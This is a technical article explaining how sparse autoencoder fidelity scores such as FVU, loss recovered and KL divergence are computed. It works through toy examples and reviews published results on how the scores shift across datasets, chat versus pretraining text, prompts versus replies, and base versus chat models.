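# How the fidelity scores of sparse autoencoders depend on data, token type and model

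## Sparse autoencoders and the scores used to grade them

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that approximates the internal activations of a larger one, usually a language model, as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers, who study how neural networks work internally, train SAEs in the hope that each direction will match something a person can name, such as a topic, a language or a tone. The approximation loses some of the original activations, and several standard scores measure how much. Each score is an average over a collection of text, and a dictionary that scores well on one collection can score worse on another.

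### From tokens to latents

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. At every token position, the model holds a long list of numbers called the activation vector, and each layer in turn adds its output to that vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and researchers most often attach SAEs there.

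An SAE has two halves. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, write them as

$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The encoder turns the activation vector $x$ into a much longer vector $f$ of non-negative numbers, most of them zero. Each entry of $f$ is the strength of one latent on this token. The decoder multiplies each active latent's strength by that latent's fixed direction (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$), then sums the results and adds a constant vector to produce the reconstruction $\hat{x}$.

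Without a limit on how many latents may fire, the problem would be easy and the answer useless, so every SAE has a sparsity rule, usually built into the function $\sigma$ or into the training objective:

- ReLU with an L1 penalty sets negative encoder outputs to zero and charges the SAE during training for the sum of the remaining strengths.
- TopK keeps the $k$ largest encoder outputs and zeroes the rest.
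- JumpReLU gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes anything below it.

The L1 penalty increases with how strongly latents fire as well as with how many are active, so the SAE learns to underestimate their strength and its reconstructed vectors are too short. This effect is called shrinkage, and it is one reason researchers developed the later rules.

Pretraining on a large body of general text produces a base model, which continues a text it is given. Further training to follow instructions turns it into a chat model. The two normally have the same layers and vector sizes, so an SAE trained on the base model will also run on the chat model, though it may not reconstruct the activations well. Some developers train SAEs for both. Google DeepMind (2025) released Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. The model page *gemma scope 2 4b it* lists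 SAEs for every layer of the pretrained and instruction-tuned versions, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters.

### Scoring the reconstruction

To illustrate the definitions, suppose a model has two-dimensional activation vectors and a vocabulary of three words, and the evaluation text has two token positions. The dictionary has three latents, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and no constant term. The first probability in each list below is for the word that comes next in the text.

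| | Position 1 | Position 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Activation $x$ | (4, 0) | (4, 4) |
| Latents active | first, at strength 3 | first at 4, second at 3 |
| Reconstruction $\hat{x}$ | (3, 0) | (4, 3) |
| Model's normal probabilities | 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 |
| Probabilities using $\hat{x}$ | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0.5, 0.1, 0.4 |

L0 is the average number of active latents per token, $\mathbb{E}\|f(x)\|_0$. Here one latent fires at the first position and two at the second, so L0 is 1.5. L0 measures sparsity rather than fidelity, but the fidelity scores mean little without it, since allowing more latents to fire generally makes reconstruction easier. Papers therefore usually plot fidelity against L0 for a series of SAEs.

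Mean squared error is $\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$, the squared distance between the original and the copy. Both reconstructions in the table miss by exactly 1, so the error is 1. On its own this number is hard to read, because activations in one model or layer may be far larger than in another. The usual remedy is to divide by the spread of the activations. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, define the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) as

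$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x-\bar{x}\|^2},$$

where $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation. The denominator is the error of a lazy dictionary that ignores its input and always returns the mean. An FVU of 0 is a perfect copy, and an FVU of 1 is no better than the lazy dictionary. In the toy case the mean is (4, 2), each activation lies at squared distance 4 from it, and FVU is 1/4. (Delisle and Tan also compute a "content" FVU, after removing the activations' single largest direction of variance.)

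Explained variance is normally one minus FVU, which gives 75% in the example. *Aligned Training* (2026), which proposes a new way of training SAEs, uses that formula. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) replaces the squared error in the numerator with the variance of the error, computed separately for each dimension. This version doesn't penalize an error that is the same on every token, because a constant has no variance. It gives 87.5% on the toy dictionary. The gap between the two formulas should be small on the data an SAE was trained on, because training can use the decoder's constant term to absorb the average error. On other data the average error may not be zero, so the two scores can differ more.

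### Scoring the effect on the model

A small reconstruction error can affect the model's predictions much more than a large one, depending on which part of the vector is wrong. To measure this effect, researchers splice the SAE into the model. They run the text through the network up to the chosen layer, replace each activation with its reconstruction, and run the remaining layers as usual. Later layers mix information between positions, so a bad reconstruction at one token can also worsen predictions at later positions.

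The basic measurement is cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\ln p$ over the text, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. It is measured in nats, and lower is better. The loss increase is the loss with the SAE spliced in minus the normal loss. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues call it delta LM loss and use it as their primary measure of fidelity. Delisle and Tan call it splice cost.

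In the toy case the normal loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$ at both positions. Splicing halves the right word's probability at the first position, which adds another 0.69 to the loss there, and doesn't change it at the second. Averaged over the two positions, the loss increase is about 0.35 nats. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) gives real figures for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model with a normal loss of 2.476 on the paper's data. An ordinary TopK SAE with 64 latents active per token took 59 hours of training to bring the spliced loss down to 2.60.

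Loss recovered puts the same information on a percentage scale. The protocol in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) consists of three runs over the same text: one with the model untouched, one with the SAE's reconstruction at the chosen layer, and one with a vector of zeros in its place. The score is

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{SAE}}}{L_{\text{zero}} - L_{\text{normal}}},$$

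which is 1 when splicing costs nothing and 0 when it does as much damage as the zeros. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of SAE tests, give an equivalent formula. Suppose that zeroing the toy model's activations cuts the right word's probability to 0.01 at both positions. The zeroed loss is then 4.61, and the toy dictionary recovers 91%.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the whole list of probabilities before and after splicing. If $p$ is the model's normal distribution over the vocabulary and $q$ the distribution with the SAE in place, then at each position

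$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}.$$

In the toy case, the divergence is 0.17 at the first position and 0.42 at the second, an average of 0.29. SAEBench rescales this divergence the same way it rescales the loss. *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) defines the SAEBench KL score as one minus the ratio of this divergence to the divergence under zero-ablation. If the zeroed toy model splits its remaining probability evenly between the two wrong words, the KL score is 82%, nine percentage points below the loss recovered for the same dictionary and text.

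### Why KL and loss increase come apart

At the second position in the table, splicing leaves the probability of the right word at 0.5 but swaps the probabilities of the two wrong words. The loss does not change, because it depends only on the probability of the token that came next. But the KL divergence is 0.42, which is larger than at the position where the loss rose.

The change in loss and the KL divergence are exactly related. At a single position, the loss changes by $\ln p(v) - \ln q(v)$, where $v$ is the next token in the text. KL is the average of that difference when the next token is drawn from the model's own distribution $p$. The two would therefore agree, on average, over text sampled from the model. Over text that people wrote, they can differ by an amount that depends on how well the model predicts that text.

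Inserting an SAE can even lower a model's loss, so the change in loss can be negative, while KL divergence cannot. In *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues report that loss recovered exceeds 100% at one site in Gemma-7B, at an attention sublayer near the end of the network. They found that their text differed from the mix on which Google had pretrained Gemma, and that even replacing every activation at this site with the mean lowered the loss. The SAE had disturbed the model in a way that happened to suit their text.

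The choice between the two scores depends on the purpose. KL is safer for describing what the model does, because a faithful copy should preserve the model's mistakes as well as its successes, and KL measures changes in both. But some of the changes in probability among wrong tokens may be noise that nobody wants to explain, so an increase in loss on the right token is better evidence that the reconstruction has lost something useful.

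### The trouble with the zero baseline

Loss recovered depends heavily on the model's loss when activations are replaced with zeros, which is extremely high for the residual stream. The Gated SAE paper reports that Gemma-7B's normal loss is 2.54, and that zeroing the residual stream raises it to 16.2 at layer 6, 30.4 at layer 13, 19.6 at layer 20 and 12.5 at layer 27. Gemma's vocabulary has roughly 256,000 tokens, so guessing uniformly among them would give a loss of about 12.5. At three of these four layers, the zeroed baseline is much worse than uniform guessing. Later layers never receive an all-zero vector in normal operation, and when they do, the model assigns high probability to wrong tokens.

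Almost any SAE looks excellent against such a baseline. At layer 13, an SAE that added half a nat to the loss, a serious drop in ability, would still recover 98%. The percentages are also hard to compare between parts of a network. Zeroing only the output of layer 13's feed-forward block, one of the components that write into the residual stream, raises the loss by just 0.045 nats. An SAE that adds 0.01 nats to the loss would therefore recover 78% there, but 99.96% in the residual stream at the same layer.

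Rajamanoharan and colleagues regard the mean activation as a better-justified replacement than zero. In the toy case, if substituting the mean gave the right word a probability of 0.2, the same dictionary's score would drop from 91% recovered to 62%. They also point out that the choice cannot change which of two SAEs scores higher when both are at the same site and run on the same text, because each version of the score is a linear rescaling of the loss increase. This makes zero-ablation harmless for ranking new designs, but it doesn't help a reader judge whether 98% is good.

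Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) made the same objection in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. Because models trained with more compute reach lower losses, they proposed converting the spliced model's loss into the amount of pretraining compute a model would need to reach it. When they spliced in an SAE with 16 million latents that they had trained on GPT-4, the model's loss corresponded to 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The same SAE's zero-ablation score, given in a footnote, was 98.2%.

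That result dates from June 2024 and describes one SAE in a model that is now old, so it should not be taken to represent what current dictionaries achieve. It is still the clearest example of how much two honest summaries of the same measurement can differ. The compute measure can be impractical because it requires knowing how the model's loss falls with compute, which someone who has only downloaded the finished model may not know. The zero baseline remains in use despite the objection to it and the compute-based alternative. SAEBench adopted the zero baseline in 2025, and both *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* and *Aligned Training* still use it in 2026.

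Chen and colleagues later reduced the loss added by splicing by fine-tuning the language model while leaving the SAE unchanged. They trained small add-on matrices to bring the spliced model's output closer to the original's, which closed 30% to 55% of the loss gap for the SAEs they tested on Gemma 2 models. The better score describes a slightly altered model, which is a drawback if the goal is to study the original. They also found that loss rises quickly as more SAEs are spliced in. With five SAEs in Llama-3.1-8B at once and no such fine-tuning, the loss reached almost 10 nats, so a good score for a single splice is weak evidence about a model with several.

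Even a perfect score would not show that the latents mean anything. Karvonen and colleagues note that an infinitely wide SAE could in theory reconstruct every activation with a single active latent per token, in effect by memorising a separate direction for each one, without revealing anything about the model. They treat the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity as necessary but not sufficient for judging an SAE.

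### What the averages run over

The formulas don't specify which text to use, so the evaluator chooses it. In the JumpReLU work, Rajamanoharan and colleagues computed all their fidelity scores on 2,048 sequences of 1,024 tokens and excluded the special tokens that mark padding and the start and end of a text. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* uses 1,000 sequences of 128 tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of pretraining text. *Aligned Training* trains its SAEs on the Pile but scores them on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Delisle and Tan took their activations from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. None of these collections consists of conversations with a chat model.

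The choice of tokens affects both the numerator and denominator of every ratio, since the variance in FVU and the zeroed loss in loss recovered are computed on the same tokens as the errors. The plain loss increase also depends on this choice. For the toy dictionary, it is 0.69 nats on the first position and zero on the second. The published figure would be the average, 0.35, which describes neither position. To judge a dictionary by any of these scores, one has to know which inputs the score was averaged over.

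## Why one dictionary gets different scores on different inputs

A dictionary's FVU can rise on a new set of inputs because its reconstructions are less accurate, because the activations vary less, or because the set contains a different mix of tokens. The published number doesn't show which of these happened. To separate them, split the evaluation tokens into slices, such as prose and code, and let $\pi_s$ be the share of tokens in slice $s$. Let $e_s$ be the mean squared reconstruction error in that slice, and $v_s$ the mean squared distance of its activations from a fixed reference point, normally the mean activation. Then

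$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\sum_s \pi_s e_s}{\sum_s \pi_s v_s}.$$

Here $e_s$ reflects the dictionary's accuracy, $v_s$ the spread of the activations, and $\pi_s$ the mix of tokens. Loss recovered is one minus a ratio of the same form, with the loss increase replacing $e_s$ and the gap between the loss with zeroed activations and the normal loss replacing $v_s$. The loss increase by itself has no denominator, so normalization doesn't affect it.

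### When the error changes

If the variance stays at 100 and the squared error rises from 20 to 30, FVU rises from 0.2 to 0.3. Here the score is worse because the dictionary is less accurate on these inputs, as most readers would assume.

The error can grow because the dictionary has no directions for something in the new activations, or because the encoder picks the wrong latents from an adequate dictionary. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows the encoder problem in a toy setting with three concepts. The training data combined the first concept with the second, and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. SAEs failed to reconstruct the missing pair, even with full supervision during training. Sparse coding, which searches for a good combination of directions separately for each input, reconstructed it.

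Rajamanoharan and colleagues ran this kind of search over the decoder directions of trained SAEs and treated the result as a practical upper bound on what an encoder could achieve. The same comparison could help diagnose a bad score on new data. If the search restores fidelity with the same number of latents, the directions were adequate and the encoder caused the bad score.

### When the denominator changes

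If the squared error stays at 20 but the variance falls from 100 to 50, FVU doubles from 0.2 to 0.4, although the dictionary is as accurate as before. A collection of near-identical forms could raise FVU in this way if their activations are more alike than those of general web text.

The denominator also depends on the reference point. For any fixed point $m$,

$$\mathbb{E}\|x-m\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|x-\bar{x}\|^2 + \|\bar{x}-m\|^2,$$

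where $\bar{x}$ is the mean of the evaluation data. Suppose the new activations have a variance of 50 around their own mean, and that mean lies at squared distance 50 from the training mean. An error of 20 then gives an FVU of 0.4 measured from the new mean and 0.2 measured from the training mean. Delisle and Tan use the training mean. Cagnetta and Acevedo (2026), in *Deep Latents, Long Memory*, measure from zero, dividing by the total squared length of the activations. They keep the customary name "explained variance" but point out that they did not center the activations. Measuring from zero can only make the denominator larger, and the score better, than measuring from the data's own mean.

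*Beyond Interpretability* (2025), a study of steering image models with SAE latents, uses FVU to decide when steering is safe, and reverts to the unsteered model when reconstruction is poor. A fixed cut-off is a reasonable safeguard, but because FVU divides the error by the variance of the activations, it will reject a smaller absolute error on data whose activations vary little.

Loss recovered has the same weakness. Suppose splicing adds 0.3 nats to the loss on two texts. On one, the normal loss is 2 and the zeroed loss is 10. On the other, which is much more predictable, they are 0.2 and 13. The scores are

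$$1-\frac{0.3}{10-2}=96.25\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad 1-\frac{0.3}{13-0.2}\approx 97.66\%.$$

The predictable text gets the better score, even though its loss rose 150%, from 0.2 to 0.5, while the other text's loss rose 15%, from 2 to 2.3.

The zeroed loss can differ between texts for reasons unrelated to the SAE. In a standard transformer, zeroing the residual stream at every position removes everything the model has computed about the text, so the remaining layers output the same probabilities at every position. The zeroed loss then depends only on how often each token occurs in the text. A text full of tokens that get low probabilities will have a high zeroed loss, which inflates the SAE's percentage.

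### When the mix changes

Suppose a dictionary has a squared error of 10 on prose, where $v_s$ is 100, and 30 on code, where $v_s$ is 60. Its FVU is 0.1 on prose and 0.5 on code. On a set that is 90% prose, the error is 12 and the denominator is 96, so FVU is 0.125. On an even mix, the error is 20 and the denominator is 80, so FVU doubles to 0.25 even though the dictionary's error on each kind of text is the same as before.

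Someone who has the slice errors for two evaluation sets can separate the effect of the mix from a real loss of accuracy. With primes marking the new set, the change in average error is

$$\sum_s \pi'_s e'_s - \sum_s \pi_s e_s = \sum_s \pi'_s\,(e'_s - e_s) + \sum_s (\pi'_s - \pi_s)\,e_s.$$

The first sum on the right is the change due to accuracy within slices, and the second is the change due to the mix of slices. In the prose and code example, the first sum is zero and the second is 8. This split depends on how the slices are defined. If the code slice changes from Python to Haskell, the effect appears in the first sum as a change in accuracy, though with finer slices it might appear as a change in mix.

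Fidelity does differ between real slices of data. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) compared the loss increase on several parts of the Pile for SAEs trained on Gemma 2. The SAEs did best on generated mathematics problems and worst on Europarl, a multilingual set of European Parliament proceedings. The paper suggested that the mathematics was formulaic and that the SAEs had been trained mostly on English, but it tested neither explanation. The loss increase was not normalized, so normalization cannot explain the gap.

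The mix of tokens can also affect the errors on individual tokens. BatchTopK, a variant of TopK, fixes the total number of active latents for a whole batch and keeps the largest encoder outputs, whichever tokens they come from. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) points out that tokens with long activation vectors can then take a disproportionate share of the active latents. The error on a token therefore depends partly on the other tokens in its batch. Replacing the batch rule with a fixed threshold at evaluation removes this dependence.

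### Two ways of averaging a ratio

The FVU formula adds up the errors and the squared distances over all tokens before dividing. An evaluator could instead calculate a ratio for each token and average the ratios. If $e_t$ and $v_t$ are the squared error and squared distance for a single token, the ratio of sums is

$$\frac{\sum_t e_t}{\sum_t v_t} = \sum_t \frac{v_t}{\sum_u v_u}\cdot\frac{e_t}{v_t}.$$

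This is also an average of the per-token ratios, but it weights each token by its contribution to the variance. The mean of ratios weights every token equally.

The mean of the per-token ratios can differ greatly from the ratio of sums. Suppose the error is 2 on each of two tokens, one at squared distance 200 from the mean and the other at squared distance 4. Their ratios are 0.01 and 0.5, which average 0.255, but the ratio of sums is 4/204, or about 0.02. A token very close to the mean can also distort the mean of ratios, because its denominator is near zero and a trivial error can produce an enormous ratio. Nor is the mean of ratios a fraction of the variance, even when it is labeled as one. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) computes each variance over all scored tokens before dividing.

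Pooling lets a very small number of tokens determine the result. Cagnetta and Acevedo calculated explained variance for SAEs on five models and found that fewer than one token in a thousand would dominate it. In layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, these tokens accounted for essentially all of the reconstruction error. They therefore excluded any token whose squared activation length was more than 20 times the layer's median. After that, the scores on the Pile and WikiText were nearly the same. This agreement is evidence only about the remaining tokens in these two collections of written text.

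The same weighting applies to directions in the activation space. Delisle and Tan write total FVU as

$$\text{FVU} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{1} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}},$$

where $w_1$ is the share of variance along the single largest direction and $\text{FVU}_1$ is the score along it. If the SAE copies that direction perfectly and has a content FVU of 0.3, the total is 0.03 when $w_1$ is 0.9 and 0.15 when $w_1$ is 0.5. A different text can change $w_1$, and so the total score, without changing either component.

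Scoring a subset of tokens separately also changes the variance that the error is divided by. Naihin and Stambler trained a standard SAE on Qwen3-8B that explained 0.77 of the variance overall. When they scored only the quarter of tokens with the longest activation vectors, dividing by the variance within that quarter, the score was −184. They attribute the gap to how little the activations vary within that quarter.

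That explanation is sound in principle, but the effect seems too small to produce the top quarter's score of −184. An overall score of 0.77 means that the mean error is 0.23 times the overall variance. Even if all the error fell in the top quarter, the mean error there would be 0.92 times the overall variance, so a score of −184 would require the variance within that quarter to be below 0.5% of the overall variance. Naihin and Stambler also report that the reconstructions in this quarter are 9.5 times as long as the inputs. Taken at face value, errors that large on the longest vectors should push the overall score far below zero. The two scores probably come from different tokens or different ways of averaging, so they shouldn't be compared directly.

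### Shifts in text, model and activations

Data is out-of-distribution when it comes from a different distribution than the training set. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) distinguishes covariate shift, where the inputs change, from semantic shift, where the relation between inputs and their labels changes. An SAE's input is also its only target, so semantic shift cannot affect its FVU. It can affect the loss scores, because they depend on the next token, which acts as a label. Two sets of text with the same contexts but different continuations could have the same FVU and different loss increases.

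An SAE's inputs are activations that a model produces from text, so they can differ from the training data because the text is different, the model is different, or both. Held-out data comes from running the same model on new text from the source that supplied the training data. A worse score on held-out data than on the training data indicates overfitting or sampling noise. Most of the published Gemma Scope evaluations use held-out data, since Lieberum and colleagues drew their evaluation text from the SAEs' training distribution unless they noted otherwise.

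The text has shifted when it comes from another source, such as chat logs instead of web pages, but the model is the same. In *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, SAEs scored better on the kind of data they were trained on. The model has shifted when someone has changed its weights, usually by fine-tuning, though the text may be the same. Activations have shifted when the vectors reaching the SAE follow a different distribution, whatever the cause.

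The text and the model affect FVU only through those vectors. If fine-tuning changed only the layers after the SAE, FVU on a fixed text would stay the same. The loss increase could still change, because the later layers might respond differently to the same reconstruction error. If fine-tuning changed earlier layers, FVU could change as well.

Unusual text need not produce unusual activations. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, trained a small GPT-2-style model from scratch on TinyStories, a collection of simple generated stories that should contain no typos. They then added typos to some of the words, so the altered text was certainly unfamiliar to the model. To measure how unfamiliar the activations were, they calculated an "energy score" from an SAE:

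$$F(x)=\frac{\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{s}+\sum_i f_i\ln\frac{1-p_i}{p_i}.$$

Here $s$ is the median training error, $f_i$ is the strength of latent $i$, and $p_i$ is how often that latent fires on training examples. The score rises when reconstruction is poor and when rare latents fire. At layer 6, the mean score was 568.7 for text with typos in half the words and 527.9 for the clean version. With typos in a fifth of the words, the scores overlapped heavily with those of the training data.

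Averaging may also explain this overlap. The researchers averaged the score over each sample, and four fifths of the words were intact, so the average may have hidden unusual activations at the misspelled words. Their fine-tuning experiment is better evidence that equally misspelled text can affect the model to different degrees, and that the energy score captures some of the difference. They sorted samples with the same typo rate by energy score and fine-tuned the model on each tenth separately. Samples above the 70th percentile gave a final loss over 3% lower than samples below the 10th.

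An auditor therefore can't tell from how unusual a prompt looks whether a dictionary will work on it. The same applies to dangerous behavior, which may or may not produce unfamiliar activations.

### Reading L0 beside the fidelity score

Suresh and colleagues expect unfamiliar input to cause higher reconstruction error, more active latents, or both. The SAE's sparsity rule limits which of these can happen. An SAE with a threshold can activate more latents when an activation is hard to describe, so its FVU may hardly change. A TopK SAE cannot activate more than a fixed number of latents, so any extra difficulty increases its error.

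Suppose each familiar activation is a sum of 64 equally strong directions at right angles to each other, and each unfamiliar one is a sum of 80. A TopK SAE with a budget of 64 reproduces the familiar activations perfectly but misses 16 of the 80 directions in the unfamiliar ones, which is 20% of their squared length. A threshold SAE with the same directions could reconstruct both perfectly, with L0 rising from 64 to 80. The new data would then lower only the TopK SAE's fidelity, and its effect on the threshold SAE would appear only in L0. A threshold SAE's L0 can also fall on unfamiliar input if many latents are weakly present and stay below their thresholds, in which case its error rises.

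For the typo experiment, Suresh and colleagues used SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty instead of TopK because they needed the number of active latents to be free to vary. When every word contained a typo, the number of distinct latents active somewhere in the sequence rose by nearly 30% at layer 6. L0 could stay the same despite this rise, because a sequence could use more distinct latents overall while using the same number at each position. The researchers also compared counts at a single token in their work on jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. Successful jailbreaks activated more latents at the last prompt token of Llama 3.1 8B than unsuccessful ones did.

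For a TopK SAE, L0 does not depend on the input. *Train One Sparse Autoencoder Across Multiple Sparsity Budgets* (2025) sets it equal to $k$. An evaluator could replace the fixed budget with a threshold. Gao and colleagues found that their TopK SAEs reconstructed equally well under either rule when L0 was lower than in training, but less well with a threshold when it was higher. A version they trained for more than one budget at once did not have this problem.

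A dictionary that uses a fixed number of latents per input can still reconstruct unfamiliar data well. In *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), TopK SAEs did well at reconstructing activations from out-of-distribution images. The fixed limit adds no extra error if unfamiliar activations need no more latents than familiar ones.

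## Pretraining text compared with chat and task prompts

Many public SAEs were trained on web pages, books and code, but people often want to use them to study a chat model answering a user. Measuring how this change of text affects fidelity requires keeping the model and layer fixed. It also helps to have an SAE trained on chats, because chats might be harder for any SAE to reconstruct.

### Two dictionaries on two kinds of text

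The experiment in *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, from November 2024, meets both conditions. The researchers trained two SAEs at the same middle layer of Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, one on the Pile and the other on LmSys-Chat-1M, which contains a million real conversations with 25 language models. Both SAEs had 32,768 latents and were trained on 400 million tokens with identical settings. The researchers then scored each SAE on 20 random examples of 2,048 tokens from each dataset.

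| Evaluation text | SAE trained on | L0 | Explained variance | Loss increase | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LmSys chats | LmSys chats | 57 | 81.16% | 0.390 | 96.18% |
| LmSys chats | Pile | 75 | 75.42% | 0.502 | 95.07% |
| Pile | LmSys chats | 71 | 74.15% | 0.616 | 93.66% |
| Pile | Pile | 63 | 80.81% | 0.280 | 97.11% |

On chats, the Pile SAE leaves 24.58% of the variance unexplained, 30% more than the chat SAE's 18.84%. On the Pile, the chat SAE leaves 35% more unexplained than the Pile SAE. Each SAE did better on its own kind of text, whereas one that had trained better by luck should have done better on both. The scores may understate the gap, because on unfamiliar text each SAE was less accurate despite using more latents per token than the other.

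The loss increases are less symmetrical. On chats, the loss increase is 29% larger with the Pile SAE than with the chat SAE, but on the Pile it is more than twice as large with the chat SAE as with the Pile SAE. The Pile is a broad mixture that probably includes some dialogue and instructions, whereas chats may contain little of its more specialized text. Both gaps look small when measured by loss recovered, at 1.1 and 3.5 percentage points.

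The researchers wrapped every example, including those from the Pile, in Qwen's chat template. A chat template is a fixed arrangement of special tokens that mark where the user's message starts and ends and where the reply begins. The Pile SAE's training data therefore contained these tokens throughout. An SAE trained on plain web text would have had no training on them, so its disadvantage on chats could be larger. The replies in LmSys came from many models, so the test doesn't measure how either SAE performs on text that Qwen would write.

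The researchers' explanation is that a dictionary has a limited number of latents, and training assigns them to concepts that are common in the data. Instructions to a chatbot are rare in the Pile. If this explanation is right, a much wider Pile SAE should do better on chats, which they suggested as a follow-up but did not test. They designed the experiment to study the direction in activation space that controls whether the model refuses a harmful request, and the chat SAE also reconstructed that direction more accurately. Their evidence comes from one small model and one SAE per dataset.

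They also trained two SAEs on the base version of the same model, one on chats and one on the Pile, and tested each on the kind of text it was trained on. Both explained about 80% of the variance. The loss increased by 0.159 on chats and 0.274 on the Pile, whereas in the chat model the matched SAEs had increased the loss more on chats than on the Pile.

In the base model, loss recovered is almost the same on chats (98.39%) as on the Pile (98.07%), although the autoencoder increases loss more on the Pile. These scores imply that zeroing the activations also added more loss on the Pile, about 14.2 nats compared with 9.9 on chats, which offsets the difference.

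### The model's own replies and the user's prompts

A conversation contains prompts and replies, which a chat model treats very differently. In July 2024, the same researchers scored them separately. They took about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a dataset for training models to follow instructions, and had three chat models write replies. They spliced in the SAE at the reply positions only, then at the prompt positions only. The SAEs were trained on the tested chat model's own activations on text from the Pile. The scores exclude a small number of tokens with extremely long activation vectors.

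| Chat model and text | L0 | Explained variance | Normal loss | Loss increase | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, Pile | 101 | 69.2% | 1.70 | 0.08 | 99.01% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, user prompts | 95 | 62.6% | 3.25 | −0.08 | 100.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, replies | 168 | 54.4% | 0.16 | 0.30 | 97.67% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, Pile | 27 | 76.1% | 2.99 | 0.43 | 95.75% |
| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, user prompts | 31 | 67.1% | 4.20 | 2.35 | 78.3% |
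| Qwen1.5 0.5B Chat, replies | 43 | 66.6% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 95.87% |
| Gemma 2B, chat version, Pile | 60 | 79.1% | 3.13 | 0.06 | 99.40% |
| Gemma 2B, chat version, user prompts | 66 | 74.4% | 6.43 | −0.03 | 100.2% |
| Gemma 2B, chat version, replies | 79 | 70.8% | 0.32 | 0.40 | 96.72% |

In all three models, explained variance is highest on the Pile and lowest on the replies, even though the SAEs use more latents on the replies. Squared error is also higher on the replies than on the Pile, by 76% for Mistral, 71% for Gemma and 19% for Qwen, so a smaller denominator cannot fully explain the lower scores.

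Mistral's normal loss on its replies is only 0.16 because the researchers used greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next token. With the SAE in place, the loss rises to 0.46, which means the typical probability of the right token falls from 85% to 63%. This increase is nearly four times the increase on the Pile, yet loss recovered drops by only 1.3 points, because zeroing the activations would raise the loss on replies to 12.92.

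For Qwen, the percentage of loss recovered ranks the two texts in the wrong order. It is slightly higher on replies than on the Pile, although the loss increase is also larger on replies (0.58 against 0.43).

On user prompts, the Mistral and Gemma SAEs recover more than 100% of the loss, so they seem to improve the model. This is probably because developers usually fine-tune chat models only on the replies, which does nothing to keep predictions of the user's words accurate. Gemma's normal loss on the prompts is 6.43, about twice its loss on the Pile, and corresponds to a typical probability of less than 0.2% for the right token. When predictions are that poor, reconstruction errors can easily raise the right token's probability by chance.

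For Qwen, explained variance and loss rank two SAEs in opposite order on user prompts. The SAE in the table explains 67.1% of the variance and raises the loss by 2.35 nats. Another SAE, trained on the base model's activations, explains only 55.3% but lowers the loss by 0.51 nats, a difference of almost three nats between the two.

A chat model's predictions of the user's next word also matter little. Its activations on the prompt matter mainly because later layers and positions use them when the model generates its reply. A more useful test would replace the prompt activations with the SAE's reconstructions and measure the KL divergence over the reply. Explained variance on the prompt avoids the problem because it doesn't depend on the model's predictions, but it can't show whether what the SAE fails to reconstruct affects the reply.

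### The same change of text in newer models

In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) repeated this comparison between types of text on six base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 2 to 9 billion parameters. They trained TopK SAEs at three depths in each model on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of pretraining text. Each SAE had 65,536 latents, with at most 100 active on any token. They then measured FVU on SlimPajama and on LMSYS-Chat-1M, keeping the model the same.

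Moving to chats raised FVU by about 5%, and moving from the base model to the chat model added a further 2–3%. Galichin and colleagues don't specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes. An FVU of 0.20 would become 0.25 if the 5% means points, but 0.21 if it is relative. Points seem more likely, because the Pile SAE on Qwen1.5 had a similar rise of 5.4 points between the Pile and chats, though that was a smaller model with a different kind of SAE.

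They also did not train an SAE on chats for the base models, so there is no matched score to show how much of the rise comes from the mismatch between chats and the SAE's training data. Chats could be harder to reconstruct with 100 latents whatever the training data, which would explain some of the 5%.

The two Qwen2.5 models were an exception, with minimal loss of fidelity at every step. Galichin and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of conversation in Qwen's pretraining data, which would make the base and chat models more alike. That is a reasonable explanation for the small loss between the base and chat models, but it is less convincing for the small loss when the text changed, because the SAE was still trained only on SlimPajama.

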